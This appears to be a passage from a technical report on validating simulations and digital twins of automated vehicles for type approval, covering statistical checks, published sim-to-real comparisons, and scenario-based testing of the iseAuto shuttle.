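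The wording doesn't make clear how far the authority may question this evidence. The authority may not "substitute its judgment" on the staff's expertise "with that of the manufacturer". Read literally, this forbids the authority to defer to the manufacturer. However, the sentence resembles a common legal formula with the opposite meaning, which would forbid the authority to overrule the manufacturer's view of its own staff.

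### Checks of the code and the numerics

Before anyone compares the twin with the real van, the manufacturer has to use three kinds of check to show that the software solves its equations correctly.

Code verification checks software for programming and logical errors. One method is to compare the software's result with the exact solution for a known case. A vehicle that brakes from 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) at a constant 7 m/s² stops after 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres. If the software returns 14.5 metres, it contains an error unrelated to tyres or brakes. The Joint Research Centre notes that the software's producer typically carries out such checks, but the vehicle manufacturer has to obtain the evidence.

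Calculation verification estimates the numerical error in a particular simulation. A simulator calculates motion in small time steps, and a simple method holds the speed constant during each step. With this method, steps of 0.1 seconds make the stopping distance about 0.7 metres too long, which is most of a one-metre tolerance. Steps of 0.01 seconds reduce the error to about 0.07 metres. Engineers can shorten the steps until shortening them further hardly changes the result.

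Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the simulation's results most. In a simple model, the braking distance is v² / (2μg), where v is the speed, μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and g is gravitational acceleration. Raising μ from 0.70 to 0.75 shortens the stop from 14.0 to 13.1 metres. Because a small error in μ matters, the manufacturer has to calibrate it with particular care. The manufacturer also has to search a wide range of input combinations for cases where the model becomes unstable or unrealistic.

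### Validation: ten stops on the track and ten in the twin

The manufacturer chooses which measures to compare between the simulation and reality, how to compare them and how closely they must agree. The European Commission gives detection rates, speeds over time and the moment of braking as examples of suitable measures. The manufacturer can validate the integrated system or separate parts of it, such as the sensor models or the vehicle model.

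In the invented example, the van makes ten stops from 50 km/h on a dry track. The average stopping distance is 14.2 metres, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.5 metres. Ten stops in the twin average 13.8 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The twin's average is 0.4 metres shorter, which is within the manufacturer's tolerance of one metre for the average.

Another ten stops would give slightly different averages, so the manufacturer has to calculate how far chance could have shifted the result. The standard error of the difference is √(0.5²/10 + 0.2²/10) = 0.17 metres. Multiplying this by about 2.18, a factor from Student's t-distribution that allows for the small samples, gives a 95% margin of error of 0.37 metres. The interval for the true difference therefore runs from about −0.77 to −0.03 metres.

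The whole interval lies between −1 and +1 metre, so the twin is within its tolerance. The interval also excludes zero, so the twin is biased towards short stops. Part 4 does not separately require a simulation to be unbiased, so a manufacturer that has declared only the tolerance would pass. This simulation would not meet the UK Government's definition of a twin, at least until the manufacturer had corrected the bias.

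The two tests can also give the opposite combination. If the manufacturer makes only three stops on the track and three in the twin, with the same averages and standard deviations, the interval widens to about −1.5 to +0.7 metres. It includes zero, so there is no statistically significant bias, but the manufacturer has not shown that the twin is within one metre. If "no significant difference" were enough for approval, manufacturers would benefit from testing less.

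The bias matters when the van has little room to stop. Suppose it has to stop within 15 metres, and stopping distances follow a normal distribution with the measured averages and spreads. About one stop in 18 would be too long on the track, but practically none would be in the twin, where 15 metres is six standard deviations above the average.

With its average corrected by 0.4 metres, the twin would still exceed 15 metres in only about three stops out of 100,000, because its stops vary much less than the real van's. The manufacturer also has to model whatever causes the variation, such as brake temperature or small differences in the surface. Alternatively, it can use the tolerance as a safety margin and require the twin to stop within 14 metres. About 16% of the simulated stops would then fail, and the manufacturer would learn that 15 metres is too tight.

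### Uncertainty and the limits of acceptance

The manufacturer next estimates how uncertain the simulated results are. It considers the input data and the model's parameters and structure, and calculates their combined effect. A common method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which the software repeats a test many times with values drawn at random from the plausible range. The manufacturer may need a larger safety margin if the results are more uncertain.

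The European Commission also asks manufacturers to distinguish between two sources of uncertainty. The first is variation inherent in the process. For example, no two stops are exactly alike. Engineers can measure this variation but not remove it. The second is missing knowledge, for instance if nobody has tested the van with worn tyres. Further measurements can reduce this uncertainty.

The assessment defines an envelope within which the virtual tool may support the approval. The manufacturer therefore lists its validation scenarios and the limits of their parameters. In the example, the only scenario is a stop from 50 km/h on a dry track.

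The two statistical tests do not show how accurate the twin is on icy roads, however well it does in them. The interval applies only to repeated stops under the same conditions, and the error could be much larger on ice. In the simple braking model, a bias of 0.4 metres on the dry track corresponds to a friction coefficient that is too high by about 0.02. If the true coefficient on ice is 0.10, the van needs 98 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but a twin with the same friction error would predict 82 metres. There is also no reason to expect the friction error to stay the same, since a tyre behaves differently on ice.

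The European Commission seems to allow some use of a simulation outside the conditions in which it was validated. It wants the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". This is reasonable for conditions between those the manufacturer has tested, such as using the twin at 40 km/h when it matches the van at 30 and 50 km/h. Extending the provision to ice, which is outside the tested range, would defeat the envelope's purpose of limiting the twin to conditions that the tests support.

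The manufacturer therefore needs other evidence if the van's operational design domain includes icy roads. It has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control in conditions that the physical tests do not cover.

### What the authority receives and what it may repeat

The manufacturer collects all this evidence in a "simulation handbook", which it submits with the corresponding release of the simulation and its data. It must maintain the handbook for as long as it uses the simulation. Results from earlier credibility assessments may be carried over, but the authority must check that they still apply.

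The European Commission requires the authority to assess this documentation. The authority may also physically test the complete toolchain, but this is optional. In the example, it could accept the comparison without repeating any of the ten track stops.

The authority has less discretion in testing the vehicle itself. It must check selected functions on a track, observe the van's general behaviour in real traffic and see how the system reacts to deliberately introduced faults. These tests show how the van drives, but they reveal an error in the twin only if someone compares the results with the twin's predictions.

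### What practitioners say goes wrong

Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad asked specialists what makes such comparisons difficult. The specialists had worked on a three-year Swedish research project that tested a Volvo XC90 on a track and in simulation, with five use cases. At the end of the project, seven participants from five partner organisations spent four hours listing and grouping the problems they had met. Ten respondents then answered a survey about causes and possible solutions.

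Only six of the 17 challenges identified were technical. Five concerned missing or incomplete requirements, four were organisational, and two concerned resources. All ten respondents had found poor agreement between real and simulated sensors and had struggled with proprietary data formats. Nine had had problems with time stamps, with choosing meaningful measures of the gap between simulation and reality, and with intellectual property.

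Sensor models can create false confidence. Suppliers do not want to reveal the weaknesses of their products, so they share simplified models or "black boxes" that others can run but not inspect. Some of the project's models were idealised and never missed an obstacle. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer has to explain why it trusts models from outside suppliers, which is difficult if the supplier keeps the sensor's limitations secret.

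At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If the clocks that time-stamp the track and simulator data differ by a tenth of a second, a comparison of positions can be wrong by more than the tolerance in the braking example.

Track time was scarce as well. Participants described hurried measurements with little or no documentation, and faulty sensors left gaps in the data that reduced the number of usable test cases. One respondent said that the small number of runs per scenario made it difficult to draw statistically significant conclusions. The three stops in the example have the same problem. When people left, the project lost their knowledge and had to restart some tasks.

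One respondent also criticised the UN's NATM guidelines for not explaining how to derive meaningful measures and thresholds for a specific use case. The Joint Research Centre has a good reason for not setting general thresholds, but somebody still has to choose one for each test, and these specialists had no established method for doing so.

The study is small, and all its participants came from one research project, so "nine out of ten" cannot be generalized to the industry. It also did not examine an actual approval. Its strength is that the participants had spent years on the same kind of comparison that the rules now demand. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad were struck that many problems persisted even though the participants knew how to solve them, often for lack of time, money or an agreement between the partners.

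### Do the assessments become paperwork?

These difficulties support the objection that a credibility assessment may reward good documentation more than a good simulation. The manufacturer chooses the measures, thresholds and validation scenarios, then reports that it has met them. It can have excellent version control, trained staff and a complete handbook while its digital twin still underestimates stopping distance. The optional scoring tables could make this worse. In the table for managing simulations, for example, formally approved documents and formal methods raise the score from 1 to 2, although neither makes the simulation more accurate.

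The documents are still useful, because an assessor could not find the bias in the braking example without the data from both sets of stops. They also commit the manufacturer to a claim that others can test. If the manufacturer states in the handbook that the twin is accurate to within one metre between 20 and 50 km/h, the authority can choose a speed and load that do not appear in the manufacturer's data, ask for the twin's prediction and then measure the real stop. The prediction has to come first so that nobody can adjust the twin to fit the result.

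Such physical spot checks are the best reply to the objection, though they find widespread errors more easily than rare ones. If the twin exceeds its tolerance in half of the conditions that the manufacturer claims to cover, five checks in randomly chosen conditions have a 97% chance of exposing at least one error. If the twin is wrong in only 10% of the conditions, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the authority would need 29 checks to reach 95%. The authority also cannot check the most dangerous scenarios this way.

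Reports from the road can reveal some of the remaining errors, but only after the vehicles have been driving among the public. The European Commission requires manufacturers to report every year on how their vehicles perform and to show that this performance is consistent with the assessment made before the vehicles entered the market.

The value of spot checks therefore depends on whether authorities carry them out and have staff who can interpret them. The EU rules make physical tests of the toolchain optional. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop still had to agree on safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need. According to UNECE, the United Kingdom and the European Commission have since proposed allowing virtual testing as an alternative to physical tests in other UN vehicle regulations. The qualifications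 required of authorities and technical services are among the issues still unresolved. If manufacturers can replace more physical tests with simulation, authorities will have fewer routine measurements to check simulations against and will have to arrange more of their own.

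## Do simulated failures happen in reality? Three comparisons

An approval authority can check whether a twin's stopping distances match those on a track, but this does not show whether the vehicle would pass and fail the same scenarios in simulation as on the track. To find that out, researchers have to run each test in both and compare the results.

Three experiments from 2020 to 2023 tested, at least partly, whether simulated failures happen in reality. One tested a pedestrian detector in artificial and simulated fog, another tested a pedestrian warning system in two simulators, and the third tested a small self-driving car on a track and in simulation. The software is several years old, but the results remain useful because comparisons of test verdicts are still uncommon.

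### A pedestrian detector in fog

Natural fog is inconvenient for road tests because it comes and goes and varies from day to day. Cerema, a French public agency that works on transport and the environment, makes fog in a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand called the PAVIN platform. Its staff control the visibility, droplet size and intensity of artificial rain. According to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), the test area is 30 metres long. Instruments measure visibility between 5 and 1,000 metres once a second and droplet size once a minute.

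Segonne and Duthon (2023), in *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, used the chamber and its twin to find out how much data a fair test of an AI-based pedestrian detector requires. Engineers cannot tell where such a detector will fail by inspecting it, so they have to test it in many conditions. Segonne and Duthon note that the result can depend on the pedestrian's type, position and orientation as well as on the weather.

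They varied the weather, pedestrians, distance to the camera, number of images and uncertainty about the fog. They also compared the chamber's artificial fog with numerically simulated fog. They measured agreement by the output of a reference detector, not by the appearance of the images. For every element they examined, the results from real and simulated data differed by less than 10%.

A small error in fog visibility can greatly affect a detector near its limit. In the standard formula, fog reduces the contrast of an object at distance d by the factor e^(−3d/V), where V is the visibility. If the visibility is 20 metres, a pedestrian 15 metres away keeps 10.5% of the original contrast. If it is really 18 metres, only 8.2% remains, so a 10% error in visibility reduces the contrast by more than a fifth.

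Simple fog simulations fade the image and add noise, while more realistic ones trace many light rays as droplets scatter them. The two approaches can produce noticeably different contrast in the same scene.

Images that look alike to a person can lead to different detections. A detector calculates a score from patterns in the pixels and reports a pedestrian if the score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, a slight difference in noise can lower the score from 0.51 to 0.49 and cause the detector to miss the pedestrian. This is a good reason to compare detections, as Segonne and Duthon did, instead of relying on image similarity.

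Similar detection rates are not conclusive either. Suppose a detector finds the pedestrian in 80 of 100 real images and in 80 of the 100 matching simulated images. It may have missed the pedestrian in the same 20 images both times, or in a different 20 in each set, in which case the results disagree on 40 images. The order of the misses matters too. At 25 images per second, 20 misses scattered over four seconds may hardly delay the braking, but 20 misses in a row last 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres.

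The comparison's real data come from artificial fog, which may differ from fog on a road. The 30-metre chamber is also too short to test detection at some important distances. A car that decelerates at 6 m/s² needs 41 metres to stop from 80 km/h, so the chamber cannot fit a test of whether it detects a pedestrian in time. Cerema scheduled a new facility, PAVIN Extreme Weather, to open on 3 October 2024, and described its large size, stable temperature and uniform lighting as advantages.

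### The same search in two simulators

A detector is only one part of a vehicle, and a simulator also has to move the car and the pedestrian. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem et al., 2020) examined how much this motion depends on the choice of simulator. The paper uses "digital twin" loosely, since neither of its two simulators represented a particular car.

Borg and colleagues tested PeVi, a system that uses a camera and other sensor data to warn drivers of pedestrians but doesn't brake. They ran it in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In both, a car drove along a straight road and a pedestrian crossed from the right.

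A search program looked for dangerous versions of this scene by varying five numbers: the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, direction and two starting coordinates. The program, a genetic algorithm, ran ten scenarios, kept the most dangerous, combined and altered them to produce new ones, and repeated this for 150 minutes. It rated a scenario as more dangerous if the pedestrian came closer to the car or to the warning area in front of it, or if less time remained before a collision.

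Borg and colleagues ran the search 40 times in each simulator and obtained 400 scenarios from each. All 800 ended in a collision or a near miss, defined as a distance of at most one metre or a time to collision of at most half a second. They counted a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. PreScan produced 229 violations and Pro-SiVIC 236, so by this measure the simulators seemed to agree closely.

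They then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one:

| Scenarios and original result | Number | Violation in the other simulator | No violation in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation in PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 151 |
| Violation in Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 24 |
| Pedestrian detected in PreScan | 171 | 38 | 133 |
| Pedestrian detected in Pro-SiVIC | 164 | 0 | 164 |

The verdict changed in 213 of the 800 scenarios (27%). PreScan reproduced nine out of ten violations from Pro-SiVIC, but Pro-SiVIC reproduced only about a third of those from PreScan.

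Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, PeVi detected the pedestrian in 45. In the other 106, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, so most of the disappearances had more to do with movement than with vision. A small difference in the motion model can have this effect. For example, if one simulated pedestrian starts at 3 metres per second immediately and another accelerates steadily to that speed over half a second, the second ends up 0.75 metres behind, which is enough to turn a near miss into a safe crossing.

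Engineers might also have chosen different repairs depending on the simulator. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 violations occurred when the car drove faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the combination of the pedestrian's direction and speed best explained the violations. An engineer with only one of these results might have worked on the wrong problem. The only pattern common to both was a violation in every scenario at 72 km/h or more.

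Borg and colleagues removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes as similar as possible, but some differences remained. The pedestrian was a man in PreScan and a woman with different clothes and arm movements in Pro-SiVIC, where mountains also hid the horizon. These differences may have affected the detections, and they would probably be even harder to control in a realistic city street scene.

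The experiment did not include a physical car. When the two simulators' verdicts differ, at most one can be right about a given real situation, but nobody knows which, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

### Trusting what two simulators agree on

Borg and colleagues recommended using several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* turned this idea into a method called digital siblings, which runs a lane-keeping program in two general-purpose simulators and prioritizes the failures that occur in both. These shared failures predicted failures in the digital twin of the Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car, better than the results of either simulator alone.

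The method can reduce false alarms if the simulators make different mistakes. Suppose each simulator wrongly fails a sound car in 10% of scenarios. If these errors are independent, both simulators will wrongly fail the car in only 1% of scenarios. Now suppose half of each simulator's errors come from a tyre model that both use, and the rest are independent. Both will then wrongly fail the car in about 5.3% of scenarios, so the second simulator removes only about half of the false alarms.

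Requiring both simulators to agree also means missing some real faults. If each simulator independently reveals a real fault 80% of the time, both will reveal it only 64% of the time, while at least one will reveal it 96% of the time. It is therefore sensible to investigate the failures found by both simulators first, but not to dismiss the others. In the experiment with PeVi, both simulators recorded a violation in 290 scenarios, and at least one did in 503.

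Shared errors are particularly dangerous when the system passes in both simulators, as in the earlier example of the shuttle and the shared pedestrian model. A third simulator with the same error would make the testers more confident without revealing the error.

The Donkey Car's twin is itself a simulator, so the reported benefits of digital siblings do not establish that simulators that agree with each other also agree with physical results. Lambertenghi and colleagues make this point about both digital siblings and MultiSim, a method that searches for failures across simulators. They suggest that tool developers document the dependencies their simulators share, which would at least help users avoid combining two simulators with the same weakness.

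### Why one run per scenario can mislead

Even a single simulator can produce different outcomes when it runs the same scenario more than once. Such a simulator is non-deterministic, and software engineers call tests whose outcomes vary in this way flaky. Some of the variation is deliberate, but it can also come from the way programs exchange data.

In Borg and colleagues' tests, Pro-SiVIC sent data to PeVi every 40 milliseconds without waiting for a reply. PeVi ran too slowly to receive everything and missed about one message in five. Each lost message doubled the interval between received messages to 80 milliseconds. At 72 km/h, the car travels 1.6 metres in that time, which is more than the one-metre limit for a near miss. The smallest recorded distance could therefore depend on which message was lost.

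To deal with this, they ran every Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. They found that the lost messages then no longer affected the outcome, since neighbouring messages contained almost the same data. This is a reasonable way to remove a communication error, but it would not suit a vehicle whose behaviour varies between runs. If a car hit the pedestrian in three of 20 runs, the most frequent result would be a pass.

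One run is also a poor basis for measuring the reality gap. Suppose a car fails a certain scenario 30% of the time, and its twin is perfect, so it also fails 30% of the time. With one run of each, the chance that one passes and the other fails is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. A researcher could easily mistake this chance difference for a flaw in the twin.

This car has only a 2.8% chance of passing ten times in a row, so ten runs would probably reveal that it can fail. Estimating how often it fails takes more runs. If a car fails six of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is still about 12% to 54%.

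EU approval rules require simulations to be exactly repeatable, so manufacturers usually fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random values. However, running the same seed ten times is no better than running it once. Testers need many different seeds and should report how many runs failed.

Lambertenghi and colleagues treat non-determinism as a separate problem that complicates measurements of the reality gap. Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty from chance but does not correct a systematic modelling error. Variation in the physical vehicle also matters, and repeating a physical test costs far more than running another simulation.

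### A small car on a physical track

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella drove a physical vehicle, the Donkey Car, around an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, at up to 5 km/h and without traffic. For the simulated version, they reproduced the track from a high-resolution picture and matched the camera's position, field of view and frame rate.

The researchers tested three neural networks for lane keeping: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each learned to steer from 30 laps driven by a person. The researchers trained one copy of each network on laps from the simulator and another on laps from the physical track, which gave them six trained networks. Under normal conditions, all six completed 50 laps without leaving the road.

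The physical car did not record its position in the lane, so Stocco and colleagues estimated it from the camera images. They used one neural network to make simulated images look like real ones and trained another to calculate the car's position from them. On images from the real track, the average error was 2.3 centimetres, or about 4% of the track's width.

These estimates showed that the cars followed different paths, even though their steering angles matched closely. If Stocco and colleagues had compared only the steering commands, they would have concluded that the simulation matched reality very well. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections, and they suggest that noisier images and the delay between a command and the movement of the wheels may be responsible.

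To provoke failures, the researchers altered the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 ordinary kinds of corruption, such as blur or artificial fog, at five strengths. They also tried adversarial attacks, which add a small, calculated pattern to the images to push the steering left or right. The car drove one lap in the simulator and one on the physical track for each of the 321 combinations of network and disturbance, 642 laps in total.

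The table shows how many laps the car completed without leaving the road:

| Change to the camera image | Combinations | Successful in simulation | Successful on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Artificial weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Compression and other loss of detail | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Adversarial attacks | 36 | 4 | 14 |

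Changes in brightness, contrast and saturation were much more harmful on the physical track, so a developer who relied on the simulator would have underestimated their effect. The totals for noise are almost equal, but the same laps may not have succeeded in both settings.

For a closer comparison, Stocco and colleagues gave every lap a severity score, which was higher if the car failed early or could not return to the track. With ordinary corruption, the score was the same in both environments for 58% of the combinations, higher on the physical track for 27%, and higher in simulation for 15%.

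The most important result for safety is that 29% of the simulated passes in this experiment gave false confidence. Stocco and colleagues analysed 86 combinations in which the simulated car had completed its lap. The physical car left the road in 25 of them, and in 21 of these it did not recover.

Simulated failures were more reliable. Judging by the published totals, about one in ten of the roughly 200 simulated failures under ordinary corruption was a false alarm. The simulator was therefore quite good at finding disturbances that could make the physical car fail, but a poor basis for concluding that a disturbance was harmless.

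Adversarial attacks, by contrast, caused more failures in simulation than on the track. The simulated car failed 32 of 36 laps and the physical car failed 22, so ten simulated failures were false alarms. Stocco and colleagues think the attacks work better on clean simulated images because the pixels are more predictable. No attack had worse consequences on the track than in simulation, and the researchers conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone.

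That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The simulated car passed only four of the laps with an attack, all with the same network, so there were very few chances to observe false confidence. A different attack or a larger car might give another result.

### Choosing which physical tests to run

Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to identify which simulated passes developers should doubt. While the simulated car was driving, they ran its neural network many times on each image, switching off random parts of the network each time. They treated the network as uncertain if its steering commands varied widely.

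They then asked what would have happened if they had repeated a simulated pass on the track only when this uncertainty was above the median. This would have cut the physical tests from 86 to 42 and still revealed 21 of the 25 failures. In the other four, which testers would have missed, the car left the track without recovering.

Stocco and colleagues describe this as a loss of only 5%, because they divide the four missed failures by all 86 tests. Dividing by the 25 failures gives 16%, which is more informative for safety. The method is a good way to decide which tests to run first if track time is short, but it is less suitable for deciding which ones to leave out.

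### How far the small-car results apply

The experiment tested only lane keeping, with one small car on one track. The fog and frost were digital changes to the image, even when the physical car was driving, so they did not affect its tyres. The programs used in the simulator and on the track were also trained on different images, so some of the disagreement may come from the training rather than the test environment.

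Chance may have contributed too, because the car drove only one lap per combination in each environment. It drove consistently on clear images in the 50 laps under normal conditions, but those laps do not show how much its behaviour varied when the images were bad. Repeating the experiment with ten laps per combination would show how often the physical car's results differ under the same conditions. Without this figure, the 29% is only a rough indication of how often simulations are misleading in general.

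*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) extended this work using a small vehicle with both a camera and lidar. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite this paper and *Mind the Gap!* as evidence that failures in simulation may transfer only partially to the corresponding physical platform.

Researchers have also used full-size cars. Fremont and colleagues, for example, specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle. These tests avoid the problem of scale, but they cost more and require more precautions when the scenarios are dangerous.

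### What researchers use as reality

The mapping study by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows how typical such comparisons are. In May 2026, they searched a large database of scientific literature and selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications. Most of these studies propose ways to reduce the reality gap, and 94% report a procedure for measuring the gap or validating a remedy.

The 94% figure offers limited reassurance because "validation" can mean very different things, so Lambertenghi and colleagues recorded what each study used as its reference. They grouped the parts of a test into the scene (the road, the conditions and the other actors), sensing, and control (including the vehicle's motion).

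| Reference for the comparison | Studies |
|---|---|
| Real scene, sensing and control | 55 |
| Real scene and sensing, no control | 49 |
| No reference for scene, sensing or control | 40 |
| Simulated scene, sensing and control | 14 |
| Other combinations | 77 |

Fewer than a quarter of the studies compared their results with a reference that was real in all three respects. Of these 55 studies, 50 included experiments with a physical vehicle or other hardware, and five used only recordings.

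Recordings are often enough to test a narrow claim, such as whether a simulated camera image resembles a real one. A claim about driving behaviour, however, requires a closed-loop test.

Studies also tend to measure the earlier stages of a test. In the corpus, 107 studies compare sensor data or perception, 96 compare driving behaviour, 37 compare vehicle dynamics, and 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions. Only eight report rates of passes and failures or of disengagements, in which the automated system hands over or loses control. Of the 61 studies that combine two or more of these four groups of measurements, only nine use at least three and only three use all four.

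These figures describe published papers, not the quality of the methods. Lambertenghi and colleagues included only English-language publications from peer-reviewed outlets since 2018, so companies may have made better comparisons without publishing them. For most of the papers, a single reviewer decided whether to include them. Many of the results would also be hard for outsiders to check, because 80% of the studies report no publicly available code, data or other test material.

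### From a better image to the same verdict

The mapping study's central argument is that reducing a visible discrepancy does not show that test verdicts agree. Researchers also need evidence that the discrepancy affects what the driving system does, and that the change in behaviour is large enough to alter the verdict.

Making simulated asphalt look more realistic does not make a test more trustworthy if the car's software doesn't use the asphalt's texture, because the car will behave the same way. Omitting a 50-millisecond brake delay from the simulator can change the result, even though nobody can see the delay in an image. At 50 km/h, the real car travels another 0.7 metres before it starts to slow down. If the car must stop at least one metre short of a pedestrian and the simulated car stops 1.2 metres short, the simulated car passes, but the real car would stop only 0.5 metres short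 and fail.

Improving one part of a simulator can make its test results less accurate. If the simulated camera detects pedestrians slightly too late and the simulated brakes are slightly too strong, the errors may cancel each other out. If an engineer then corrects only the camera, the simulated car will stop too early. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for experiments that vary discrepancies one at a time and in combination, to learn when their effects add up and when they cancel out.

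They also want researchers to publish matched simulated and physical runs with all four combinations of verdicts: pass in both, fail in both, pass only in simulation, and pass only in reality. A single agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the last two. If the real car passes 950 of 1,000 easy scenarios, a simulator that always reports a pass will agree with reality 95% of the time but miss all 50 failures. The published results should therefore separate routine scenarios from those close to the limit.

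For some purposes, a simulator can be useful even if its errors remain. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to Sim2Val, a 2025 method by Luo, Yang and colleagues that combines many simulated runs with a smaller number of matched pairs. It relies on a statistical technique known as control variates. In a simple version, testers calculate:

estimate for reality = average of the real runs + b × (average of all simulated runs − average of the matched simulated runs)

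Here b is a factor that depends on how strongly the simulated and real results are correlated. Suppose a real car keeps an average distance of 1.8 metres from pedestrians in 20 scenarios. Its twin averages 2.1 metres in the same 20 scenarios and 2.4 metres in 10,000, so the 20 were evidently a little harder than average. With b = 1, the twin's constant error of 0.3 metres cancels out, and the estimate for reality is 1.8 + (2.4 − 2.1) = 2.1 metres.

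The benefit depends on the correlation between the simulated and real results. With a correlation of 0.9 and a very large number of simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls to about 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of what it would be with the real runs alone. Running about five times as many physical tests would have the same effect. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls only to about 91%.

The method requires the matched scenarios to be a fair sample of all the scenarios. Testers can easily violate this condition by choosing only scenarios that are safe or convenient to stage. The method also estimates an average, so a car with a comfortable average distance may still hit a pedestrian in a rare situation that none of the 20 physical runs included.

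## From safety requirement to test verdict: an automated shuttle and Baidu Apollo

Even with an accurate twin, reaching a verdict requires someone to choose the scenarios and define failure precisely enough for a program to recognise it in thousands of runs. Two research projects show how this works. One tests a university shuttle bus in Estonia, and the other tests Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu.

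### A twin of the iseAuto shuttle

The iseAuto is a small driverless bus that Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) developed with industrial partners. According to TalTech, the first version drove in public in September 2018. *Use Case #1 AV Shuttle*, a draft course page on roboticlab.eu, describes the shuttle as an electric vehicle that carries up to eight passengers and has a top speed of about 25 km/h. Autoware, an open-source driving program, controls the shuttle. If something blocks the lane, Autoware's planner calculates several tracks parallel to the planned route and steers onto one that is free.

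The twin has two main parts, a model of the shuttle and a model of its surroundings. *Autonomous Vehicle for Industry 5.0* (Sell, Malayjerdi and colleagues) describes three overlapping shapes for the vehicle. The simulator uses a plain box to detect collisions, a finer shape to reflect simulated lidar and radar beams, and the most detailed shape to show what the shuttle looks like. The box matters most for a verdict on collisions, because if it is 20 centimetres too narrow, the simulator may report a near miss where the real shuttle would scrape a parked car.

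In *Autonomous Driving Validation and Verification Using Digital Twins*, Pikner, Malayjerdi and colleagues modeled the surroundings from drone photographs. The drone flew in a grid pattern at constant height and photographed the area from three angles. Software combined the photographs into a cloud of three-dimensional points, which the researchers cleaned and sorted into categories. Glare on the lens or a small error in the photographs' positions can degrade this cloud. The simulator gets the lane positions from a separate road map.

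The simulated lidars have the same arrangement as those on the real shuttle. Autoware drives the simulated shuttle in a closed-loop, software-in-the-loop test.

The simulation was useful even before the shuttle attempted a difficult manoeuvre. Autoware filters out lidar points that belong to the ground and groups the rest into objects. Malayjerdi (2021), in *Autonomous vehicle evaluation by simulation*, found that the shuttle detected a stopped car from 32 metres with one setting of the ground filter but only from 18 metres with another. At top speed, the shuttle covers those 14 metres in about two seconds.

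### How a situation becomes a test

Malayjerdi (2023), in *Scenario-based Validation of Safety and Performance of an Autonomous Vehicle*, a doctoral thesis, describes scenarios at three levels of detail:

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | The shuttle passes a parked car |
| Logical | The parameters and their ranges | The car is 5 to 50 metres ahead and up to 0.4 metres to either side of a reference line |
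| Concrete | One value for each parameter | The car is 14 metres ahead and 0.2 metres to the left |

Only concrete scenarios can run in a simulator. A program can generate hundreds of them from one logical scenario. The Tallinn researchers also used the tool Scenic to place the same situation in different parts of the campus map.

The next step is to define the verdict. Malayjerdi's criteria include the following:

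| Criterion | Type | The run violates it if |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Safety | The shuttle hits the other vehicle |
| Distance | Safety | The shuttle comes within 0.5 metres of it |
| Deceleration | Safety | The shuttle brakes harder than 6 m/s² |
| Emergency stop | Safety | The shuttle makes an emergency stop in its own lane or the passing lane |
| Completion | Performance | The shuttle does not finish the manoeuvre |
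| Return to lane | Performance | The shuttle is more than 25 metres past the other vehicle and has not returned to its lane |

Testers need both types because a shuttle that never moves will satisfy every safety criterion in the table. Pikner and colleagues also check the stages of the driving software separately. For example, they compare the objects that Autoware detects in each frame with the objects actually in the simulation, and they add noise to the satellite positioning signal to see how far the estimated position drifts. If the shuttle hits a car, these checks can show whether the software failed to detect the car or detected it but planned badly.

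### What the simulated shuttle did wrong

In the 2021 simulated tests, the shuttle first had to pass a stopped car on an otherwise empty road, which it did in several places. The researchers then added a third vehicle that approached from behind and overtook both. They varied its speed and the lateral positions of the vehicles, and some runs ended in a collision. The shuttle checked only a limited area beside it for traffic and did not predict where the approaching vehicle would be when the shuttle changed lanes. Malayjerdi concluded that the overtaking program was not safe to use on the real shuttle without such a prediction.

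The thesis reports 300 repetitions of a simple overtaking manoeuvre in a simulator that bypasses the lidar processing and gives Autoware the other vehicle's position. Only about half were completely successful, so a tester who ran the manoeuvre once could easily have recorded a pass. The shuttle collided in 15% of the runs, came too close in 10%, and made an emergency stop in the passing lane in about 20%.

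Another experiment combined a fast simulator with a detailed one. Malayjerdi generated 120 positions for a parked car and first ran them in SUMO, a two-dimensional traffic simulator, without Autoware. In 79 of them, the simulated shuttle failed to pass the car. He then selected the 87 scenarios in which the car was less than 20 metres ahead and ran them in the detailed simulator with Autoware in control. The shuttle completed the pass in 36, never started it in 50, and abandoned it in one. It needed about 12 metres of space to start the pass.

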